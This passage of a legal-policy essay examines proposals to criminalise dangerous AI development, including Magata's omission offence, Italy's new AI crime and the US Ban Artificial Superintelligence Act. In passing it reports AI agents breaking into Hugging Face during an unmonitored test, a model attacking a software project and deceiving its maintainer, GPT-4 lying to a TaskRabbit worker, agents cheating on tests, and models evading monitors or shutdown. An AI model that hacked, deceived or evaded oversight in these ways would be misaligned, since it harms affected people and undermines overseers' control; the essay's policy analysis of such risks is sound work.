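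American lawyers have good reasons to doubt that a prosecution based on recklessness would succeed. Under the Model Penal Code, a person is reckless if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and her conduct is a gross departure from what a law-abiding person would do. A prosecutor would have to prove this beyond reasonable doubt while expert witnesses disagreed about whether the risk existed. Courts normally judge risks from experience, such as what can happen when someone fires a gun into a crowd or builds a bridge with weak steel. They have no such experience to draw on here, because no laboratory has ever lost control of a superintelligence.

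An expert's estimate of, say, a 5% chance of catastrophe might not fill that gap. *The Ontological Problem of Risk and Endangerment in Criminal Law* (2011) argues that the usual understanding of risk as probability cannot explain most of the endangerment offences based on the Code. The company could also defend the risk as justified by pointing to the medical benefits of its research and to competitors who take the same risk, which makes a gross departure from normal conduct hard to show.

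The wording also varies between states. In New York, for example, the conduct must actually create a substantial risk of serious physical injury. Even a conviction would achieve little, because the Code makes the offence a misdemeanour, a minor crime.

Prosecutors are more comfortable pursuing a case after someone has died. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the alleged use of ChatGPT in planning a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University. Endangerment law could probably also apply to a developer who ignored repeated alarms about an AI system controlling hospital ventilators. That case resembles accidents courts have seen before, but endangerment law works worst for the danger that most worries Magata.

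### A new interest to protect

Magata finds no protected interest in current law that matches what superintelligence would threaten, so he proposes a new one, the "autonomous existence of humankind". By this he means preserving the present situation, in which humans exist autonomously.

The new interest adds little in the case of extinction, because the law already protects the life of each person who would die. It matters more if humans survive under a machine's control. Laws against slavery and false imprisonment protect individuals from other people, and might not apply to a population that kept its everyday freedoms but no longer decided anything important.

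The word "autonomous" makes the new interest hard to define. Kolt describes people who gradually hand over lawmaking and judging to AI agents and so lose autonomy by their own choices. If the interest covers this loss, a company that sells drafting software to parliaments could count as endangering humankind. Limiting it to subjection by force would leave out the route to disempowerment that requires the fewest assumptions. Magata recognises that legislators may have to define the interest more concretely, but leaves the definition to later research.

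### What researchers would have to do

A Japanese government conference published draft guidelines for AI research in 2017. Magata considers such guidelines valuable but too weak, because nobody has to follow them. He argues that researchers who expect a bright future and do not want to fall behind their rivals would continue regardless. He concludes that only criminal law is binding enough. This conclusion is too quick, because he does not explain why binding measures milder than prison, such as administrative fines, inspections and orders to stop, would fail.

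The offence Magata proposes would apply before human-level AI exists, a period that includes every advance in computing so far. He recognises that a statute must therefore specify the stage of research at which the duty begins, but he does not say what that stage is.

The guilty act would be an omission. Researchers would have to include a program that prevents hostile behaviour towards humans and a safety system that keeps the AI under control. Leaving out either one would be enough to commit the crime, just as a taxpayer commits an offence by not filing a return. Lawyers call this a genuine omission. If a parent lets a child starve, by contrast, the prosecutor must also prove that the failure to act caused the death.

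Some researchers might work in secret to avoid the inconvenience of regulation. Magata would prohibit secret research, and suggests making certain reports compulsory and punishing people who do not file them. This offence would be easy to prove, since a court need only check whether the report arrived. In *A Criminal Law for Citizens*, Duff is wary of such offences, and his discussion of overcriminalisation includes the British crime of failing to give the police certain information about terrorism. A group hiding its research will also not report itself, so a reporting duty works least well against the laboratories that most need watching.

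Magata leaves the penalties open because he sees a conflict between retribution and prevention. A researcher who creates a remote and uncertain danger deserves a light sentence, but that may not deter anyone from risking a catastrophe. German traffic law ties the maximum sentence to the danger, so drunk driving on an empty road carries up to one year in prison, and up to five if the driver has put somebody in concrete danger. On that scale, leaving a safeguard out of an AI system that has done nothing alarming would carry a short sentence at most, and a much heavier one would give researchers more reason to hide their work.

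### Punishing a broken rule

Duff and Marshall (2015), in *'Abstract Endangerment', Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, offer a better foundation for the offence Magata proposes than Magata does. They begin with a driver who goes round a blind corner on the wrong side of the road when nothing is coming. He endangers nobody, but he has still taken an unjustified risk of doing so. German theorists call this abstract endangerment. Magata's researcher is in a similar position, except that nobody knows whether this kind of research could endanger anyone.

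Their harder example is a driver who is over the alcohol limit but knows, perhaps from tests, that this amount does not affect her driving. She takes no unreasonable risk, so the danger of her conduct cannot justify punishing her. Duff and Marshall point out that preventing accidents overall is not enough to justify a strict limit either, because the same reasoning would allow the state to punish people who had done nothing wrong whenever that reduced harm.

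The argument for criminalizing dangerous AI research before any harm occurs has two stages. First, the state may regulate a risky activity if the rules reduce harm effectively and do not burden people unreasonably. Second, once a legitimate rule exists, citizens ought to obey it, and breaking it is a wrong even when the particular breach is safe. The state then has a good reason to make the breach a crime, though other considerations may outweigh it.

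Under this reasoning, an AI researcher could not defend herself by claiming that her own system was harmless. The reasoning also applies to research that is dangerous only in combination with what others do. A published training method may contribute to a catastrophe only if another laboratory misuses it, or if it is combined with the work in hundreds of other papers. Duff and Marshall discuss the same difficulties with guns that thieves might steal and rubbish that many people throw into a river. They expect legislators to prefer specific rules in such cases, because a general duty to take care gives people too little guidance.

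Environmental law already punishes some conduct before it causes harm, and Magata cites it to show that early punishment is not unusual. Xie and Faure (2025), in *A Criminal Law Shield for Nature*, distinguish three models. "Abstract endangering" requires only the breach of an administrative rule, such as running a plant without a permit. "Actual endangering" requires a real threat to the environment. An "independent" crime punishes serious damage even if the company complied with its permit. American prosecutors often do not have to show either harm to the environment or an intent to harm it, according to a post from Marquette Law School. Mandiberg (2009), in *Locating the Environmental Harm in Environmental Crimes*, thinks the American statutes are well suited to punishing affronts to regulatory authority but take too little account of harm.

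Legislators punish polluters even when they have caused no damage, but an agency has usually issued permits and set limits beforehand, using evidence of what the chemicals do. Magata proposes similar punishment for dangerous AI research without such an agency, set limits or comparable evidence.

He cites Ashworth and Zedner (2012), in *Prevention and Criminalization*, on the need to keep the prohibited conduct narrow. The two Oxford scholars have long studied how far a state may go in the name of prevention. Walen (2013), in *Prevention and the Limits of the Criminal Law*, reviews a collection they edited with Patrick Tomlin as part of a project to find principles that would "guide and limit" preventive coercion. Walen notes that the book does not supply a complete account. Zedner and Ashworth (2019) warn that growing demands for protection have led states to adopt more coercive preventive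 laws, which weaken civil liberties.

A common limit on criminalising conduct before it causes harm is to require a more blameworthy state of mind the further the conduct is from harm. This helps explain why preparing a murder is a crime only for someone who intends to kill. Magata's offence is much more remote from harm than buying poison for a murder, and it requires no intention to hurt anyone. Only a very precise definition of the forbidden omission could make up for this.

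### Three tests of proportionality

Magata accepts that the offence he proposes must be suitable for its aim, necessary and balanced. He considers suitability the main obstacle because he says a legislature must confirm "with considerable certainty" that the conduct is harmful. It would have to show how a particular omission in a laboratory leads to the end of human autonomy.

This is harder than showing that superintelligence is dangerous. Let $p_0$ be the chance that a project ends in catastrophe without the safeguard, $p_1$ the chance with it, and $r$ the chance that somebody beyond the law's reach causes the same catastrophe anyway. If the two sources of danger are independent, the safeguard reduces the total risk by

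$$(p_0 - p_1)(1 - r).$$

If $p_0$ is 2%, $p_1$ is 1.5% and $r$ is 50%, the reduction is 0.25 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but a legislature would need estimates of all three. Magata's scenario concerns only $p_0$. If the safeguard does not work, $p_1$ equals $p_0$ and the law does not reduce the risk, however dangerous the research is.

Some courts are less demanding than Magata. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court asks only whether a law could help achieve its aim, and gives the legislature room to make predictions when the science is unsettled. In 1994 it upheld criminal penalties for cannabis although experts still disagreed about the harm. An AI safety offence might well pass that test if there were some evidence that the compulsory safeguard worked.

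Making the research a crime is necessary only if no milder measure would work as well. A licensing agency could stop a training run before it began, while a prosecutor usually acts afterwards. *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, the opening chapter of a 2024 volume edited by Gless and Whalen-Bridge, advises against expecting much from criminal law in controlling new technology. It favors strict licensing of self-learning robots, with compensation for victims, over punishing people merely for developing them. But it also regards criminal law as the logical choice for anyone who wants to suppress a technology altogether, perhaps because of its long-term consequences for humankind. Magata does not want to suppress the technology, so this argument does little to support his position. He could say that a rich company treats fines as a cost, whereas its managers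 cannot pay somebody else to go to prison for them. That would justify adding criminal penalties to a licensing system, but not replacing the system with them.

The final test balances the benefit of the law against the freedom it takes away. His design does better on this test than a ban, because researchers who install the safeguards may continue. The size of the threatened harm also counts in its favour. With about eight billion people alive, reducing the risk of extinction by 0.25 percentage points would save 20 million lives on average. If anyone could defend these numbers, that benefit would justify a considerable burden on AI companies.

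### When the harm is beyond measure

In case the evidence proves too weak, Magata asks whether a legislature must observe proportionality at all when the possible harm is immeasurable. He doesn't answer the question, but he seems to have some sympathy for an exception, since elsewhere in the article he warns against making criminal law "useless" by clinging to traditional theory.

If the evidence were good, no exception to the balancing test would be needed, because the test already accounts for enormous harms. An exception would make a difference only where nobody could show that the law reduced the risk. If the harm counts as infinite, even a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing it outweighs any finite harm the law causes. A government could use the same reasoning to search every large computer without a warrant, imprison people who publish algorithms, detain talented programmers in case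 they later build something dangerous, or ban whole fields of virology. It could also impose prison sentences of any length, because proportionality is what limits them.

The reasoning would not reliably support even the offence Magata proposes. He fears that regulation may drive research underground, where it could be more dangerous. Even a small chance that his law would cause the catastrophe this way would be multiplied by the same infinite harm. By the same reasoning, a government that thought only advanced AI could prevent a deadly pandemic could make it a crime to slow AI down. When the stakes are infinite on both sides, a legislator can only compare probabilities, which the exception was supposed to avoid. At the end of his article, Magata himself calls for a calm assessment of how realistic the harm is.

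### Italy's offence of omitting safeguards

Italy now has a crime that resembles part of Magata's design. Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* reports that Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026 took effect on 30 September. It adds Article 437-bis to the criminal code, immediately after an old offence of failing to take precautions against workplace accidents. According to LaPresse (2026), Justice Minister Carlo Nordio denied that the government was criminalising everything and said the offence filled gaps that new technology had opened.

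Rinaldini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, sets out the elements on the basis of the draft that went to parliament:

- The defendant designs, trains, produces, sells or professionally uses a high-risk AI system.
- She leaves out technical measures suitable for preventing malfunctions or alterations, or the necessary human oversight.
- This creates a concrete danger to somebody's life or safety, to public safety or to the security of the state.
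- She acts intentionally or with gross negligence.

The draft provided for one to five years in prison if the danger was to individuals, and two to eight if it was to the public or the state, with lower sentences for gross negligence. The final version deals separately with professional users who intentionally omit human oversight. Companies can also be liable if the crime was in their interest or to their advantage. Studio Cataldi explains that the advantage may be just the money saved on safety checks, or an earlier launch. A benefit to the company would therefore be much easier to prove than under Diamantis's proposal to treat AI agents as employees.

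Two elements of the offence make it a poor fit for what Magata targets. First, the system must be "high-risk", a term from the EU's AI Act, which classifies systems mainly by purpose, such as sorting job applications or running critical infrastructure. An experimental model in a laboratory probably does not qualify, however capable it is. Second, the offence requires a concrete danger. Rinaldini welcomes this requirement because it prevents mere breaches of regulations from becoming crimes, but a prosecutor who must prove a real danger from superintelligence faces the same problem as an American prosecutor charging reckless endangerment.

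Critics in Italy have already questioned how clearly such an offence is defined. The scholar Picotti complained that the earlier enabling law told the government to create these omission offences without giving it clear criteria. In a submission to parliament, *Dlgs di adeguamento della normativa nazionale alle disposizioni dell’AI Act* (2026), Meta objected that the draft did not define "suitable" measures, refer to any technical standard or protect developers who followed one. Judges would decide afterwards what a developer should have done, on questions that divide even experts. Meta also noted that Denmark, the only other member state with criminal provisions for the AI Act so far, provides only for fines.

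Meta's objection is sound, even though the company has an interest in avoiding prosecution. The Council of the European Union has published a text acknowledging that the technical standards for high-risk systems are late. According to noze's *Italian AI Act decrees* (2026), the EU has postponed its main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027. For more than a year before the detailed European duties apply, therefore, an Italian engineer could face prison for omitting suitable measures.

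Meta proposed that an omission should be criminal only if it breached a specific duty that the AI Act imposed on the defendant. Duff and Marshall reach a similar approach from legal theory, in which the state makes rules before it punishes people for breaking them.

### A one-sentence offence

A statute based on Magata's article might read as follows:

> Anyone who develops an AI system that could reach human-level ability, and knowingly leaves out an appropriate safety system or an appropriate program to prevent hostile behaviour, commits an offence.

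The wording is not clear enough. "Could reach" might describe a student's experiment or only the largest model in the world. A threshold based on computing power would be clearer, but it would soon be out of date because better algorithms achieve the same ability with less computing. "Appropriate" has the same defect as "suitable" in the Italian draft.

If the mental element of the offence is knowledge, the prosecutor must prove that the researcher knew her system could reach human-level ability. A researcher who sincerely doubted this would be innocent, but a colleague who had warned everyone about the danger and then gave in to pressure from her managers would be guilty. Replacing knowledge with negligence would avoid this result, but a court would then have to decide what a reasonable researcher believes about the future of AI.

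The wording "anyone who develops" is both too broad and too narrow. It includes a junior programmer with no say over safeguards, but does not clearly include somebody who removes the safeguards from a finished model. Italy covers such removal with a separate offence of altering a system.

Drafters face a general choice here. The American law professor Michael Cahill contrasts a single broad rule against risky conduct with many offences that each target a specific risk, and finds practical problems in using endangerment offences as a solution. For AI, a broad rule is vague and a specific one will age quickly. An agency that can update its requirements reduces both problems:

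> Anyone in charge of an AI system on the regulator's published list commits an offence if they train or run it knowing that a safeguard the regulator requires is missing.

| Case | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| A student trains a small model without safeguards | Unclear | Not guilty, because the system is not on the list |
| A director who thinks human-level AI is impossible omits a safeguard from a listed system | Not guilty if the prosecutor must prove she knew what the system could become | Guilty |
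| A company installs every required safeguard, but its system escapes | Depends on whether a court finds the safeguards appropriate | Not guilty |
| A secret laboratory builds a system unknown to the regulator | Possibly guilty, if anyone finds out | Not guilty, unless there is a separate duty to report |

The second draft is easier to obey, and violations of it are easier to prove. It covers systems in testing as well as training, which matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an unmonitored test. Under the second draft, the manager in charge would be guilty only if the regulator had listed the model and required monitoring during tests, and she knew the monitoring was missing.

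The drawback is that Parliament would decide who can be sent to prison but leave the most important question, what conduct they can be imprisoned for, to the regulator. In some countries, constitutional rules limit how much of a crime's definition a legislature may delegate.

### Is there an appropriate safeguard to require?

In 2026, a regulator could already require developers to keep test systems off the internet, record what agents do, have a second system monitor them, and give a named person the authority to stop a test. An inspector can check each of these measures. OpenAI adopted compulsory monitoring for many of its tests after the July intrusion, so developers could comply with such a rule.

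The difficulty with Magata's program against hostile behaviour is that no developer has a method that reliably makes a capable system behave as intended. A filter for hostility could also miss an attack that a system carries out only to finish its task, as the attack by Mythos 5 suggested.

The measures that a regulator can specify are also becoming somewhat less effective. A rule requiring a monitor to read a model's written reasoning might be sensible this year but nearly worthless in two years, as models come to need less of that reasoning, and companies could still comply with the law by following it. The regulator could instead require a result, such as a monitor detecting 99% of simulated escapes. But that figure would cover only the escapes that testers had thought of, by systems that may have been performing below their full ability.

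A legislature could therefore make it a crime to leave out particular precautions against the kind of incident that happened in July. It would have evidence that those precautions help, and developers would know what to install. For superintelligence, the legislature could require a shutdown mechanism, and a court could establish whether the director had included one. But nobody yet knows whether the mechanism would work on a system that was more capable than its operators and had a reason to keep running.

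## The US bill to ban superintelligence

A legislature that doubts whether any safeguard would hold can ban the building of superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed such a ban in September 2026. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 and unveiled the full bill, S. 5493, on September 23. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders is the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. OpenAI also released its model Astra on September 3, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI.

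The bill covers superintelligence, advanced AI and "precursor" systems. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes how the bill defines the first two, and Del Schlangen quotes its clause on precursor systems in the libertarian magazine Reason.

| Kind of system | How the bill identifies it | What the bill does |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | It exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Bans it permanently |
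| Precursor system | It has at least one listed trait that "could lead to" superintelligence | Bans it |
| Advanced AI | Its training took 10^25 or more operations | Pauses work on it, then requires federal approval |

### Which humans must it beat?

The sponsors' first summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as any system that shows, or "can easily be modified" to show, abilities that "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks. A system that only matches humans is AGI by most definitions, so a ban using this definition would have covered AGI too. According to Stan, the bill as introduced instead requires a system to do better than humans.

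It is still unclear which humans the bill compares AI with. If it means the median person, the bill would outlaw a model slightly better than that person at most tasks, though Genewein and colleagues would call such a model only AGI. OpenAI's Charter also defines AGI as systems that outperform humans, which is close to the bill's description of the offence.

Whether superintelligence already exists depends on which humans the models are compared with. Suppose an average adult and one of the best models of December 2026 each had to translate a contract, find the bug in a program, prove a theorem and summarise the research on a rare disease. The model would do better nearly every time, but it would beat the best specialist in each field much less often. A court could therefore find that several companies already sell superintelligence if it compared models with average adults, but probably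 not if it compared them with leading experts.

In the blog post *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Ganglani (2026) argues that no current model comes close to meeting the bill's definition, because the best ones still fail tasks that a competent intern can do. But the definition is about beating people at most cognitive tasks, and a system could do that while failing some of an intern's tasks. "Most" also has no fixed meaning without a complete list of cognitive tasks, which nobody has.

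The second part of the definition concerns danger. Ganglani points out that the two parts are alternatives, so a system that could design a lethal pathogen might qualify without being generally intelligent. It would be difficult to prove that a system could disempower humanity, since nobody can safely demonstrate it. A prosecutor would have to infer a much larger ability from small tests, and the developer would find experts to dispute that inference.

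### The precursor traits, applied to a current model

The ban on precursor systems is an attempt to act before anyone has to settle those arguments. A system counts as a precursor if it has any one of six traits listed in the bill. Reason identifies two of them, the "capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. Claude Mythos 5, the Anthropic model that attacked a real software project during a British government test in July, is a good test case for this definition.

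| Trait | Evidence | Does Mythos 5 have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | METR attributes most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI | Probably |
| Hacking | It tried to get malicious code into the project | Yes |
| Deceiving humans | It used deception to pressure the project's maintainer | Yes |
| Helping to design weapons | In 2025 Anthropic could not rule this out for a much weaker model, Claude Opus 4 | Depends on how much help counts |
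| Modifying its own functions | An agent can rewrite its own tools and instructions, but can retrain itself only if somebody gives it access | Unclear |

Deception is the broadest of these traits. In 2023 tests, GPT-4 told a TaskRabbit worker that it had a vision impairment so that he would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. If that is enough to qualify, the ban covers models that nobody now considers close to superintelligence. A model must also be able to represent false beliefs to write a detective story or play poker, so it's hard to see how a developer could remove that ability altogether.

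Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the AI that frontier laboratories have today. The sponsors come close to agreeing, since they said when they announced the bill that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". They may want this result. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's Senate office, Casar calls for an immediate ban on AI systems "too powerful to control". But according to Roll Call, he also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs.

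The two positions are compatible if developers can remove the banned traits and keep the rest of the model. According to the sponsors' summary, a new federal agency would supervise such removals, including, for example, removal of the ability to subvert shutdown commands. Removal would be hardest where the dangerous skill is also the useful one, as when a model finds security flaws that engineers could repair but attackers could exploit.

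### Who could go to prison

The precursor ban applies to anyone who develops, possesses, funds or deploys such a system. Using it inside the company counts as deployment, so the ban would cover internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Read alone, "possess" also covers a student who downloads an open model with a listed trait and a safety researcher who keeps a copy to study. "Fund" covers a venture capitalist and perhaps a bank that lends for a data centre.

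Few of these people want to create superintelligence, but the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so an executive could be guilty without being sure that her system had a banned trait. The precursor offence would also be easier to prove than one based on Magata's article, because a model's ability to hack does not depend on its developer's beliefs about the future.

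A recklessness standard also puts companies that test their models at a disadvantage. A company that lets METR evaluate its models may receive a report that they are speeding up AI research, and that report would then be the prosecutor's best evidence. A rival that ran no tests could say it did not know. The new department could remove this advantage by making such tests compulsory.

Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which Ganglani explains as dissolution by a court. Dissolution would be an unusual federal punishment, because states normally charter American companies and can revoke those charters. It might also be too severe for prosecutors to use. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in the Enron scandal, and the firm collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned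 the conviction three years later. Few people would believe a threat to dissolve Google, because much of the world relies on its search engine and email service.

Dissolving a company doesn't destroy its model, because a liquidator usually sells the company's assets to pay creditors, and the banned system might be the most valuable of them. The sponsors' plan therefore has the new agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

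### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Sanders and Casar describe the 20-year maximum as "similar to existing penalties" for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The main federal statute on that crime sets much harsher penalties, but it also requires more proof of guilt.

| Law | Conduct | State of mind | Prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act (42 U.S.C. 2122 and 2272) | Taking part in developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon | Knowing | 25 years to life |
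| 18 U.S.C. 832 | Helping the nuclear weapons programme of a foreign terrorist power | Wilful or knowing | Up to 20 years |
| S. 5493 | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying a banned AI system | Recklessness is enough | Up to 20 years |

The maximum penalty the bill's sponsors propose matches the one for helping a terrorist power's weapons programme. It is lower than the Atomic Energy Act's maximum for building a bomb, but the bill would allow courts to convict people who only took a risk.

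The comparison is even weaker on what each law forbids. The Atomic Energy Act defines an atomic weapon as a device that uses atomic energy and whose principal purpose is to serve as a weapon or to help develop one. People working on a power station don't build such a device by accident, but an AI model has no single purpose, and its developer may discover a banned trait only after training it. Congress also passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946, a year after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what the weapon did.

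### A pause until a department is ready

The pause on advanced AI would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Its threshold of 10^25 operations matches the one the EU's AI Act uses to presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about twice that amount, so the pause would cover most serious attempts to build a frontier model.

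A fixed threshold loses its force as algorithms improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, then after *t* years the computing power needed to match a model that is at the threshold today is

$$\frac{10^{25}}{3^t}.$$

After two years that is about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, far below the limit. A company could keep each training run under 10^25 operations and still produce better models. The tripling is an assumption, and progress might slow if researchers could no longer experiment at the largest scale. But a long pause would need a lower threshold or one based on what models can do.

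The pause might well be long. The Department of Homeland Security opened within months of Congress creating it in late 2002, but mostly by combining existing agencies. The AI department would have to hire several kinds of experts whom the companies pay extremely well. "Fully staffed" is also a strange condition, because a president who opposed the department could leave its posts empty and so prolong a pause that he opposed even more. Supporters could see the condition as an advantage, since it would give the companies, which could not resume until a working regulator existed, a strong reason to lobby for one.

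After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public release. An advisory board would provide independent scientific advice. However, the charter would be of little use if the ban on precursor traits remained as broad as it looks, because almost any model capable enough to need a charter would probably have at least one of those traits.

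### Why supporters want a ban now

Sanders argues that it is irresponsible to let AI companies build stronger systems when their leaders admit that they don't fully understand the ones they have. His office's press release quotes earlier commitments by Meta to "stop development", by OpenAI to "halt further development" and by Anthropic to pause scaling or delay deployment if their models outgrew their safeguards. The sponsors say that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to act on these commitments, and present the bill as a way to hold them to their promises.

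The companies could reply that they promised to stop under certain conditions and that they decide whether those conditions exist. OpenAI did pause part of its training after the July intrusion. Casar answers that no other industry sets its own limits according to how much risk it is willing to take. This is his strongest argument, although it supports independent regulation at least as well as it supports a ban.

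The press release also describes the July intrusion, quoting agents that wrote "We should obey collective" and discussed sacrificing themselves. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents behind these alarming messages were mostly trying to cheat on a test. The intrusion is good evidence that a leading company could fail to contain its own agents, but much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would want.

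Some employees of AI companies support the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who says superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. Insiders know more about the technology than the public does, but those who sign such statements are not a random sample of their colleagues.

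Miotti (2026) opposes waiting for another warning shot in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. If he is right, the gradual approach of punishing companies after small incidents wastes time that governments may not have. But lawmakers learn from small incidents which precautions fail, and a ban passed without that knowledge is more likely to forbid the wrong things.

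The permanent ban that Sanders and Casar propose goes further than some of its supporters' reasons justify. If the objection to superintelligence is that nobody can control it, the ban should end once somebody can. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a prohibition until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and strong public support for it. Scholz also speaks of a ban "for the foreseeable future". A later Congress could repeal a permanent ban, but the people who wanted to build superintelligence would have to make the case for repeal.

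### Vague crimes and free speech

Under the US Constitution, a criminal law is void if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had applied it by imagining the typical version of a crime and guessing how dangerous that version was. The Court added that a law may still require a jury to assess the risk of what a defendant really did.

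A trait that "could lead to" superintelligence seems closer to the clause the Court rejected, because a jury would have to imagine how a present ability might develop into a system that nobody has built. The phrase might cover even a longer memory if the six traits are only examples, but if they are the whole list, the vagueness is limited to words such as "greatly". A manager might know that a model has doubled her team's pace but believe that only a tenfold gain is "great" acceleration. That would be a mistake about the law, which is normally no defence, so she could go to prison.

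The department could solve much of this by publishing tests and thresholds, but Duff and Marshall's justification for punishing harmless breaches depends on the rules being in place first. Congress could therefore delay the criminal penalties for precursor traits until the department had defined those traits. The pause would protect the public in the meantime.

A developer might also claim that the ban violates freedom of speech. American appeals courts have accepted that computer code can be speech, but in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), one of them upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. A ban on training and running dangerous systems similarly targets what those systems do, so the claim would probably fail for most of the companies' work.

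Researchers who publish would have a better case. The bill does not list publication as a forbidden act, but a prosecutor might treat posting a model's weights online as deployment, or a detailed paper on training methods as a contribution to development. Courts are very reluctant to block publication in advance. In 1979, however, a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information.

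### A ban in one country

President Trump, who sees AI as a race, told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead of China. On this view, a US ban would let a rival win. Supporters of a ban can answer that nobody wins by building a system that escapes its builder's control, but this argument persuades only people who already expect such a loss of control.

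Even for someone who cares only about catastrophe, a ban in one country could make matters worse if the research moved abroad. Let *p* be the chance that an American laboratory causes a catastrophe if there is no ban, and *r* the chance that a foreign one does. If the two are independent and the ban removes the American risk entirely, it reduces the total risk only if the foreign risk afterwards, *r′*, satisfies

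$$r' < p + r - pr.$$

If *p* is 10% and *r* is 5%, the foreign risk could rise to 14.5% before the ban did net harm. If *p* is only 1%, a rise from 5% to 6% would cancel the benefit. The figures are invented, but they show why the two sides talk past each other. The more dangerous people think American laboratories are, the more foreign progress they can accept in return for stopping them.

The risk from abroad might also fall, because Chinese developers learn from American research and a government that bans superintelligence at home can more credibly ask others to do the same. The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to prevent its development elsewhere. Sanders compares this to Ronald Reagan's nuclear arms treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, but Reagan did not give up American weapons before he negotiated. Casar acknowledges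 that some people in the technology industry oppose a compulsory pause without an international agreement. Congress could meet that objection by making parts of the bill depend on such an agreement, although it cannot force a president to conclude one.

### Banning recursive self-improvement alone

In November, a day after METR published its estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). He then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against it would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. But as Reason notes, the Act mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it. The nearest equivalent in the Act is the trait of being able to automate or greatly accelerate AI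 research.

That trait would be a poor basis for a narrow bill, because it concerns what a system can do. A model good enough at programming to speed up AI research is also good enough to speed up drug research, and the Act would ban it for both uses. A law against recursive self-improvement could instead forbid a particular use, such as letting AI develop its own successors without human direction. The two approaches would treat some ordinary laboratory practices differently.

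| What the laboratory does | The Act's research trait | A ban on self-improvement without human direction |
|---|---|---|
| Simple software tries thousands of training settings overnight | Arguably covered, since it automates part of the research | Not covered |
| Engineers use a model to write most of their code | Covered if this greatly accelerates the research | Not covered |
| A model plans, runs and judges experiments, and a manager approves each large training run | Covered | Depends on how much the manager really checks |
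| A model designs and trains its successor with nobody's approval | Covered | Covered |

The third practice would cause most of the trouble. If the law requires only a signature, companies will hire someone to sign. If it requires the manager to understand each decision, it will slow research considerably, and more so as the models improve. Congress could limit the computing power that AI systems may use for research on their own. Computing power is easier to measure, but a developer could get around the limit by dividing the work into smaller projects.

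A narrow ban has two advantages over the full bill. It would leave existing products alone, and it would address rapid self-improvement, the step in Magata's argument that makes the others urgent. If AI does not rapidly improve itself, people have more time to notice and correct mistakes. The ban's main weakness is that it would be hard to enforce, because the forbidden conduct takes place on a company's own computers and may look much like permitted research.

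### Prospects in the new Congress

S. 5493 will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Cappelletti said in September that it was unlikely to pass because Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats will control both houses from January, so committees could hold hearings and votes on it. But most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. Trump told the UN that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he seems very unlikely to sign a bill that pauses the industry and creates a Cabinet department to supervise it. Overriding a veto would take two thirds of both houses.

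Some people who take the danger seriously do not support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for pushing Congress to act but called for "a more measured approach". Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI is also seeking a ban and says it is working with legislators elsewhere. The law firm Pinsent Masons doubted the American bill's chances before it was introduced.

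A milder proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, already has sponsors from both parties. According to Whitesides's House office, it would have a federal standards agency track how much AI systems contribute to building their successors. The bill would not prohibit anything, but a government would need those measurements before it could enforce Casar's ban.

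## Civil liability sized to catastrophe

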